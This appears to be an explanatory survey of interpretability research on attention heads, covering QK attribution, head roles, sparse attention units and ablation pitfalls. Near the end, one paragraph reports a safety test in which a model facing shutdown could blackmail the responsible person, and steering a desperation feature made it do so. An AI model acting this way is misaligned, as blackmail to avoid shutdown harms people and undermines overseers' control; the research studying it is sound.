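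The indirect-object circuit depends on information about the position of the first "John", but Wang and colleagues had not worked out how the model represents it. Kissane and colleagues ablated the SAE features in layer 5 one at a time and found three that clearly mattered. All three responded to repeated words that had previously come just before or just after "and". The model therefore seemed to record whether "John" came before or after "and" in "Mary and John", instead of counting positions.

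They also tested this without the SAE. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from sentences that had different names and additional text in two places. These sentences changed every position but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its score difference, on a scale where removing the outputs counts as 0%. When the replacement sentences differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", the model retained only 43%. The features thus explained something that patching whole heads had not, though the earlier study had shown which layers to examine.

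### Copying heads and previous-token heads

Olah discusses in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) how to describe whole heads in terms of features. The idea is that a head's OV circuit often applies the same transformation to many different features. A *copying head* turns a feature X into a feature "say X", which leads the model to produce X. A *previous-token head* attends to the token before and turns X into "the previous token was X". If $d_X$ is the direction of X, and $\lambda$ is a positive number, this means that

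$$W_O W_V\, d_X \approx \lambda\, d_{\text{say X}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad W_O W_V\, d_X \approx \lambda\, d_{\text{previous was X}}.$$

This would explain why the same heads worked for basketball, baseball and tennis. They seem to turn a feature for a sport into a feature for saying its name, and their OV matrices don't change with the sport. The name movers of Wang and colleagues also fit this description, with people's names in place of sports.

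The choice of score also matters. A copying head that reads X writes "say X", so comparing its output with the direction for X may miss it. A researcher would have to compare it with the direction for "say X" instead, or convert the output into token scores, as Batson, Chen and Jones did.

Olah relates this to an older test from 2021, when Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had no way to extract features from superposition and had to use tokens instead. They took positive eigenvalues of a head's token table, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, as a sign of copying. With two tokens, a copying head might have the first of these tables, and a head that promotes the wrong token the second:

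$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first table has eigenvalues 2 and 1, and the second has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The token embeddings serve as simple features X in the early layers, and the rows of the output matrix serve as the matching "say X" features in the late layers.

The test can go wrong. The table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

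also has only positive eigenvalues, but attending to the second token raises the first token's score by 5 and its own by just 1. With actual features, a researcher could check directly whether each X leads to its own "say X". Olah presents this as a clearer way of thinking about familiar heads and doesn't report new measurements. An induction head has the OV circuit of a copying head, and what sets it apart is how it chooses where to attend.

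### Heads for rows, columns and boxes

It is easier to judge whether heads match features when the rules of the task show which features would be useful. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely. In Sudoku, each digit must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3-by-3 box.

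Kniazev and Fijalkow first looked for features with linear probes. Probes for the digit in a given Sudoku cell were right at most 80% of the time. Probes for whether a digit is already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers, for all 243 combinations of digit and region. To check that the model uses the directions these probes found, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the activations to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box. Making this change at layer 4 lowered the model's score for placing that digit in the cell by about 25 points, from an average of 16.8, and changed its preferred move in 99% of cases.

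They then looked for heads that work with the same regions. At the token that marks the end of the puzzle's clues, many heads in the middle layers attended mainly to the digits in one box, or in a group of three neighbouring rows or columns. Converting the heads' outputs into scores for possible moves showed that the head for a column lowered the score for placing a digit elsewhere in that column if the digit was already there, and raised the score if it was missing.

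Such a head should prevent illegal moves, so removing it should make them more likely, but only in its own region. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages over 1,280 puzzles and measured the change in the scores of illegal moves. For comparison, they measured the same change in a region of the same type that the head doesn't specialise in:

| Head | Its region | Change in its region | Change in the comparison region |
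|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Middle box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The comparison shows that removing any of these heads does not simply make the model worse at Sudoku. This result is more specific than the one for French because it shows both what each head affects and something similar that it does not affect. Heads and regions do not correspond one to one, since some heads cover several regions and some regions have several heads.

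The experiment tests the search formulas less directly. Kniazev and Fijalkow chose the heads by their attention patterns and their effects on the scores for moves, not by comparing the heads' outputs with the probe directions. The ablations therefore show that the heads enforce the rules for their regions, but not that they write the features the probes found. The researchers also knew from the rules of Sudoku which features to try, whereas in a language model they would usually have to discover the features first.

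## How do features explain where an attention head looks?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from features for "Sally" at the earlier token to the output "Sally". The edge is correct, since the model evidently copied the name, but the graph holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't show why the model copied from "Sally" and not from "visiting" or "sad".

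Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended attribution graphs to explain where attention heads look in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They say the older graphs, which left this out, were useless for many prompts. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the model could copy any of the letters, and the interesting part is how it attends to the right one. In *Progress on Attention*, an earlier informal update from the same group at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had described explaining where heads attend as the core remaining problem in understanding attention.

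### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

When a head attends from position $t$ to position $s$, the score before the softmax is

$$\text{score}_{t,s} = \frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = h_t^\top W_{QK}\, h_s, \qquad W_{QK} = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The score is *bilinear*: if either vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the scores for those parts. An SAE on the residual stream provides such a sum. It writes $h_t$ as a bias $b$, plus the active features' directions $d_i$ at strengths $a_i$, plus an error. It does the same for $h_s$, with strengths $a'_j$. Multiplying out gives

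$$\text{score}_{t,s} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j\, G_{ij} + \text{terms with a bias or an error}, \qquad G_{ij} = d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j.$$

Kamath and colleagues call this *QK attribution*. Each term pairs a feature on the query side (the token the head attends from) with a feature on the key side (the token it may attend to). The matrix $G$ depends only on the head's weights and the feature directions, while the feature strengths depend on the prompt.

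Suppose two features are active on the query side with strengths 2 and 1, and two on the key side with strengths 3 and 0.5. If the rows of $G$ are (0.5, 0) and (0.1, −0.4), the terms are:

| | Key feature 1 (strength 3) | Key feature 2 (strength 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (strength 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Query feature 2 (strength 1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2 |

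The score is 3.1, and nearly all of it comes from one pair of features. A researcher can look up the labels of both features and test the explanation by removing one of them. Without key feature 1, the score would drop to −0.2.

The bias terms also contribute to the attention score. A term that combines the query-side bias with a key feature makes the head attend more to tokens with that feature, whatever the current token is. A term that combines a query feature with the key-side bias is the same for every key position, so it cancels out in the softmax.

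Real tables are much larger. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, an informal post about layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, calculates these kinds of connections without running the model, and finds the QK circuits generally harder to interpret than the OV circuits. Jermyn and colleagues were experimenting with QK diagonalization, a way to shrink the table. It trains separate encoders for a head's queries and keys, and lets query feature $i$ interact only with key feature $i$, which would reduce the 10,000 pairs to 100.

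A token's score alone also doesn't determine how much attention it receives, because the softmax normalizes the scores across all positions. With only one other position, a score of 3.1 gives an attention weight of 0.88 if the other score is 1.1, but only 0.12 if the other score is 5.1. Explaining why a head attended to "Sally" may therefore require explaining why the other tokens scored lower. QK attribution can be applied at every position and includes negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues still have to look for the important negative terms by hand.

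Competition also means that when whatever drew attention to a token is removed, that attention has to move to other tokens. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) gives an example from a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". Removing one query-side unit from one head shifted its attention sharply to the first token, with attention weights changing by up to 0.775. This was the clearest response in 2,160 tests, so it is not a typical result.

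### Each head's share of an edge

QK attribution explains why a head attended to a token, but a researcher also needs to know which heads mattered for a given edge. Take a source feature at position $p_s$ with strength $a_s$ and direction $d_s$, and a target feature one layer later at position $p_t$ with strength $a_t$ and direction $d_t$. Head $r$ contributes

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(d_t \cdot W_O^r W_V^r\, d_s\big)\, A^r_{p_t,p_s}$$

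to the edge, where $A^r_{p_t,p_s}$ is its attention weight. Kamath and colleagues call this number the *head loading*. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and from the residual stream's direct connection.

Suppose $a_s = 2$ and $a_t = 1$. A head with an OV term of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 0.8. A second head with an OV term of 1 and an attention weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.2. With the same attention weight, the second head would copy the feature twice as strongly as the first, but it attends to the token so little that it supplies only a fifth of their combined loading.

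The formula works only for features in adjacent layers. Between more distant features, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can go through any one of the 12 or bypass them all, so it has 13 options at each layer. Over five layers, that gives $13^5$ routes, or more than 370,000, not counting the different tokens it could pass through. Cross-layer transcoders don't solve this problem.

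Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and calculated edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can still involve several heads, but no longer a chain of them. They also tried SAEs on the attention outputs and a kind of transcoder that moves features between tokens, but errors in both built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs. Without transcoders, edges through the MLPs may again hold only for the prompt being studied.

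### Induction on "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues used both tools to trace how the model repeats "Sally". At the second "Aunt", a small set of heads reads the "Sally" features from the earlier token and promotes features for saying "Sally". Their QK attributions suggest that the heads attend to that token because it is a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, the researchers chose heads with high loadings and scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits. The heads could still copy the same information if they attended to the token. When the features were fully removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is better evidence about attention than ablating the heads would be, because ablation also removes whatever they copy.

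Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3–10% of the model's heads in this experiment. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head compensates. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

The token "Sally" also has to carry the information that it follows "Aunt". Nearly all the strong edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" ran through the same few heads, which act as previous-token heads on this prompt. Their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side.

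A head can have several independent reasons to attend to the same token. When a prompt mentions an aunt called Mary Sue and ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after Mary" features on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features on the two sides also interact. Mismatched pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", do not interact strongly. A head that compared tokens along a single direction could not produce this pattern, because if both matching pairs contributed, the mismatched pairs would too.

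*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes induction more generally in these terms. In simple induction, "current token is X" on the query side matches "token after X" on the key side, but X can also be something other than a token, such as a sound. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The largest term pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, just as it copies a token in simple induction. Only the matching differs, and it would be hard to describe without features.

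These explanations leave out position. If a text mentions several people with titles, a previous-token head should attend from each name to the most recent title, but the words' features may not be enough to pick out that title. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) found that when there are several earlier matches, induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B use different strategies depending on the context.

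Many models represent position with *rotary embeddings*, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. If each token of distance adds 60 degrees, two identical unit vectors have a dot product of 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1 and −0.5 at distance 2. The entries of $G$ therefore change with distance, even though the features stay the same. QK attribution can account for the rotation, but you can't infer the rotation from a feature's label.

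The method also helped explain an example from the earlier attribution graphs, where the model completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". A limited set of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large". Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict French synonyms of "small", such as "faible". Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

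### Choosing the correct option

In another prompt, the model has to say what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answers "B", but the older graph showed only an edge from "B" to "B". Kamath and colleagues found a fairly small group of heads behind this edge. In their QK circuits, an "about to answer a multiple-choice question" feature interacts with a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. The query-side bias also interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so these heads tend somewhat to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues later described a broader role for one of these heads.

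The researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. In two further versions, they also added the feature to the tokens of option A or option C. They took the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of the mechanism.

The "correct answer" feature seems to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but its origin cannot be fully traced because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens. Errors are a particular problem for attention scores because they affect both the query and the key. If features account for 90% of what a head reads at the query position and 90% at the key position, pairs of features account for only about 81% of the score.

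The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that this can't be the main mechanism. A language model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so if the options come before the question, it can't mark an option as correct while processing that option. Yet some models do almost as well in this order. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct scored 98.6% with the question first and 91.8% with the options first.

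The post compares the heads that contribute most directly to the right answer for each order. In all three combinations of model and question type it examines, the two lists of heads are nearly identical, and the top heads have the same ranking. If the heads work just as well without a "correct answer" feature, they probably don't depend on it when the question comes first either.

This is a serious objection, but the same heads can attend to the same option for different reasons. If the question comes first, the match could involve a "correct answer" feature, and if the options come first, it could involve the content of the question. The post acknowledges that its analysis can't distinguish between two mechanisms that use the same heads. Its experiments also covered only Llama 3 models, whereas Kamath and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. Calculating QK attributions for both orders in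 one model would be a much better test.

### Heads for agreement and disagreement

Asked to answer yes or no, Claude 3.5 Haiku says "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, although they had expected it to.

They found two groups of heads instead, which they call *concordance* and *discordance heads*. Both attend from the colour to "banana". The colour and banana features affect their scores in opposite ways:

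| Pair of features | Score of concordance heads | Score of discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" and "banana" | Raised | Lowered |
| "red" and "banana" | Lowered | Raised |

In the yellow prompt, the concordance heads attend to "banana" and activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". In the red prompt, the discordance heads attend to "banana" and activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No". Both sets of heads read much the same information at "banana", but a different set attends to it in each prompt.

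Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than the reverse, possibly because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement, while a single clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

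The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", a feature at "23" for numbers spaced 5 apart interacts with a feature for "5". This raises the score of the concordance heads and lowers that of the discordance heads. Replacing "5" with "6" reverses both effects. The model apparently checks whether the sum has the right property without first calculating the answer. But the evidence covers only a few prompts, and the researchers don't yet know what other properties these heads can check.

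Luger and colleagues studied another head in the same model that responds to things that don't belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which the words alone don't explain. The largest term in the attention score paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature, which an earlier head had copied to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with the other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

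They also gave the model 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. This is only part of what the head does, since many of the texts on which it is active don't fit this pattern.

### Heads that read and write the same concept

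In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that use a single concept in both circuits. When the concept is active at a token, such a head attends to other tokens where it is active, then writes more of the concept. Su and colleagues' search for "French" heads had considered only what a head writes.

For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues calculated a direction $c_{\text{in}}$ before the attention layer and a direction $c_{\text{out}}$ after it, both from labelled examples. They scored each head by

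$$\hat\gamma = \frac{(W_Q c_{\text{in}})\cdot(W_K c_{\text{in}})}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \hat\lambda = c_{\text{out}} \cdot W_O W_V\, c_{\text{in}}.$$

Some models need small adjustments for normalisation. A positive $\hat\gamma$ means that the attention score rises when the concept is present on both sides, and a positive $\hat\lambda$ means that the head passes the concept on. A head counted as aligned only if both values were positive and unusually high compared with those for 5,000 random directions with similar statistics.

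Every concept had at least one aligned head in each of the three models tested, which included image and text models. The median was six heads per concept, and the maximum was nine. Aligned heads occurred throughout the models but were most common in the early to middle layers. The counts may be too low because the procedure tests only the best head at each depth.

These heads make the differences between tokens grow. If $s_i$ is the concept's strength at token $i$, a perfectly aligned head changes it to

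$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j A_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(\gamma\, s_i s_j).$$

Take two tokens with strengths 2 and 1, and let $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The stronger token gives 88% of its attention to itself and ends up with strength 2.94. The weaker one gives the stronger token 73% of its attention and ends up with strength 1.87. The gap grows from 1 to about 1.07.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that when a few tokens are much more active than the rest, the gaps among the strongest tokens grow fastest. This could explain why the most active tokens are the most reliable sign that a concept is present. After very many layers, though, the relative differences among the strongest tokens would disappear.

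They then removed heads in order from most to least aligned and compared the effect with removing heads in random order. For 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing the most aligned heads first shrank the gap between the top 5% of tokens and typical ones more than random removal did. The exceptions were appliances, electronics and TVs in the image model CLIP. The researchers ran this test only at the depth with the most aligned heads in each model, so the effect may be weaker at other depths.

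This search is much easier to automate than reading QK attributions, but it finds only heads that match a concept with itself. It can miss the concordance heads, which match "yellow" with "banana", and induction heads, which match "Mary" with "token after Mary", because neither kind needs a high $\hat\gamma$ for any single concept.

### Are SAE features what a head compares?

QK attribution depends on the SAE's features being the right units. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find the directions a head compares without using an SAE. They collect queries $q$ and keys $k$ that match in one respect, along with others that don't, and keep everything else the same on average. The difference

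$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

isolates the part of the interaction that depends on the match. A singular value decomposition then gives the matching directions in the queries and the keys, and shows how many there are.

The first test of the method used small attention heads trained to find a token by two hidden properties. When the head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each. Swapping both properties between two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect. When the head had too few dimensions, it stored the properties in superposition, and the method no longer separated them properly.

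Even with enough dimensions, the heads split each property into smaller independent parts. A researcher who defines a feature by choosing matching examples may therefore choose a larger unit than the model uses. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, including heads that pick out list items in a given category. Because the score is linear in the query, they can calculate how much of the score the known features leave unexplained.

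Heads may also be the wrong units to study. A head can do several jobs or share one with other heads, which researchers call *attention superposition*. If several heads share a job, explaining the attention of just one can be misleading. Jermyn and colleagues tested for this by training replacement units that could move information using any mixture of a layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each unit to a single head, the model typically needed two to four times as many active units for the same accuracy, and the units attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens.

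### Sparse units for attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace a whole attention layer with thousands of small units. Their method, Lorsa, does for attention what a transcoder does for an MLP. Each unit $i$ reads one direction $v_i$ and writes one direction $o_i$:

$$z_{i,t} = \sum_s A^{(i)}_{t,s}\,(v_i \cdot x_s), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} z_{i,t}\, o_i.$$

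Here $x_s$ is the layer's input at position $s$, and only the $K$ units with the largest $z_{i,t}$ are active. The terms of the first sum show which tokens the information came from. Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar replacement layer and found some interpretable heads, but ran into training problems they could not solve.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 heads of a layer with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active at each token. Each group of 128 units shares a QK circuit, which gives 256 different attention patterns. He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional QK circuits too, but accuracy fell considerably when they made the circuits smaller. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

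About a quarter of the units were spread over several of the original heads. One such unit, in the small model Pythia-160M, performs induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5. Its queries contain features for the current token, such as "thank" or "with", and its keys contain features for a "you" that follows the same word. QK attribution for either of those two heads would have shown only part of this mechanism, mixed with whatever else the head does.

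In another example, Llama-3.1-8B uses three units to carry the first number in "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

He and colleagues also had a language model judge how well descriptions of the units predict their activity. In 24 comparisons with SAE features across the layers of Pythia-160M, the units did better in six, worse in three and about equally well in 15. So the units are about as interpretable as SAE features, with the advantage that each has its own explanation of where it attends.

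Several of these researchers belong to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which has combined Lorsa with transcoders in *complete replacement models*, which replace both the attention layers and the MLPs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can use these models to generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas and Austin example. The graphs show attention units as nodes alongside the transcoder features. For each attention unit, the site lists the individual features and the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention.

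These graphs avoid the problem of functions shared between heads within a layer, but researchers still have to check them against the original model. The units still use a softmax, so positions compete for attention as they do in ordinary heads. The features also don't capture position, and OpenMOSS's documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, strongly recommends copying the rotary embedding settings directly from the original model.

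## Does a head found through a feature really serve that concept?

Su and colleagues found five heads for "San Francisco" by comparing the heads' outputs with an SAE feature, but reversing those heads also removed other Californian cities from the model's answer. Calling them San Francisco heads could mean that their output correlates with the feature, that they affect whether the model names the city, or that they mainly serve that concept.

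Showing that a head contributes to a concept takes different evidence from showing that the concept is the head's main role. Suppose a head is strongly active on 1,000 tokens in a sample of ordinary text, and 50 of them relate to San Francisco. On those 50, the head's output may closely match the San Francisco feature, and removing the head may stop the model from naming the city. Both findings would be correct, but 95% of the tokens on which the head is strongly active would be unrelated to San Francisco. A search that uses only texts about San Francisco can't reveal this.

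### Four heads on ordinary text

To find out what a head mainly does, researchers have to observe it on text that wasn't chosen for the concept. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues released HeadVis, an interactive tool they built for this purpose. It shows the texts on which a head attends most strongly and the tokens it most often attends from and to. It can also split the head's attention scores and outputs into contributions from features. The team used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

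One head matches line endings by sound, such as "gleam" and "dream". It also performs ordinary induction. At the end of "I'm", for example, it attends to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". Someone who found this head through a feature for rhyme might miss this and call it a rhyming head. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match opposites, words across languages, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". The usual induction score doesn't count such matches, because it averages a head's attention only over exact repetitions of a token.

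One head in an early layer does three unrelated things. Earlier work found that it helps the model keep track of line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends between the parts of years and long words. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviours account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at.

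Luger and colleagues also checked whether the behaviours differ inside the head, because tokens that look different to a person can produce similar activations. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. The analysis would miss differences outside those directions, and they treat the method as a source of hypotheses, not a test.

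A researcher who found this head through a line-break feature would have been right that it serves line breaks but would have missed its other two functions. Even a correct label may not predict exactly when a head responds. The features suggested that the head should handle every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

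A head can combine unrelated jobs more easily than a neuron can. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, at varying strengths, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head can write information about years in one direction and information about words in another, and later layers can read them separately. Ablating the head removes both, even if only one matters to the behaviour under study.

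The head that selects the right option in multiple-choice questions behaves differently on ordinary text, where none of its strongest examples are multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues examined its attention in other settings, including a sentiment classification function and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, key-side features marked some content as relevant, and query-side features indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The head then copied the content, so "correct answer" seems to be only one of many such marks.

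To see whether the head treats these marks alike, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, although they were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. When the researchers did the same for a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years. Their best guess is that the multiple-choice head has a single, very general job. But they studied only a handful of examples, and they can't describe the job precisely enough to test the description on every text.

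The remaining head responds to things that don't belong together. It attends mostly between places, but also between some people and sports teams. For example, the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net, and the head attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd". Luger and colleagues wrote their 185 sentences with one foreign city to test this pattern. It held in 98% of them.

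The head's QK circuit explains this result. Luger and colleagues calculated the head's query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the average query and the average key. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices are applied, a country and its own cities have a mean similarity of +0.17. The head therefore reverses the sign of the relationship, so the country's own cities score lower and a foreign city attracts the most attention.

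The same relationship appeared in the text about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, lowered the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.10, almost as low as with "Zambia" itself (0.08). This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't establish what the head mainly does, since some of its strongest examples have nothing to do with places.

### Active features that do not affect the answer

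The feature a search starts from can be misleading too. Researchers usually label features by the texts that activate them, but a feature can be active without affecting the output. The 2025 paper *SAEs Are Good for Steering* therefore distinguishes features that are sensitive to the input from features that affect the output.

In a May 2026 note from Anthropic, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe a model that answers "Green" when asked for the colour of grass. Two of the features active on the prompt look nearly the same. Both respond to code about the colour green, and the words they promote most are all related to green. They are also active on the same token and in similar layers. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change the answer.

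The two features connect to different later features. Goel, Kauvar and Turner ranked these connections with TWERA, which weights the connection between two features by how strongly they are active together. The feature that had no effect connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, such as #6dbe5b. The feature that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one for saying "green".

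If this explanation is right, the hexadecimal feature should matter when the answer is a hex code. When asked for the hex value of green, the model answered 00FF00, and suppressing the feature changed the answer to 0000FF, which is blue. This result makes the explanation much more convincing because it rules out that the feature never affects anything. It also shows that a causal claim about a feature has to specify the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the effect of steering varied by input and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

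Goel, Kauvar and Turner then tested whether downstream connections help more generally. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which suppressing only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. If the right feature comes in place $r$ out of $n$, the score is

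$$\frac{r-1}{n-1},$$

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. The average score depended on the information that Opus received:

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard descriptions, Opus did little better than guessing. Downstream features helped, but even the best score corresponds to ranking the right feature between second and third in a group of five. Opus ranked each group several times with the features in different orders, which reduces noise from the ordering, but ten groups are still too few to say how large the improvement would be on other features.

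The same note applies the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail the person, but strengthening the others didn't.

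A search for heads can go wrong in the same way. Someone who began with the hexadecimal feature might find heads that read it and mistake them for the heads that produce the answer "Green". It would be safer to suppress the feature on the prompt first, and look for heads only if the answer changes.

### Why removing a head can mislead

Ablation has its own problems. When a head is missing, the rest of the network may make up for part of the loss, so a head can matter a great deal even though its removal changes little. Researchers call this *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it as

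$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

The logit is the model's score for the correct next token, and DE is the head's *direct effect*, the part of the score that comes straight from the head's output. Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5, but replacing its output with something unrelated lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

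Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several kinds of model. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost output, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair is just a result of normalisation. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the final residual vector by a number $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Several components usually push towards the same token, so removing one of them tends to shorten the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges the contributions that remain. For a head with no components after it, the change is

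$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If a token has a score of 10, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no other component has responded.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where that effect is largest. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, and they consider the average a rough indication. They also give 30% as normalisation's share of the repair, which is a different quantity.

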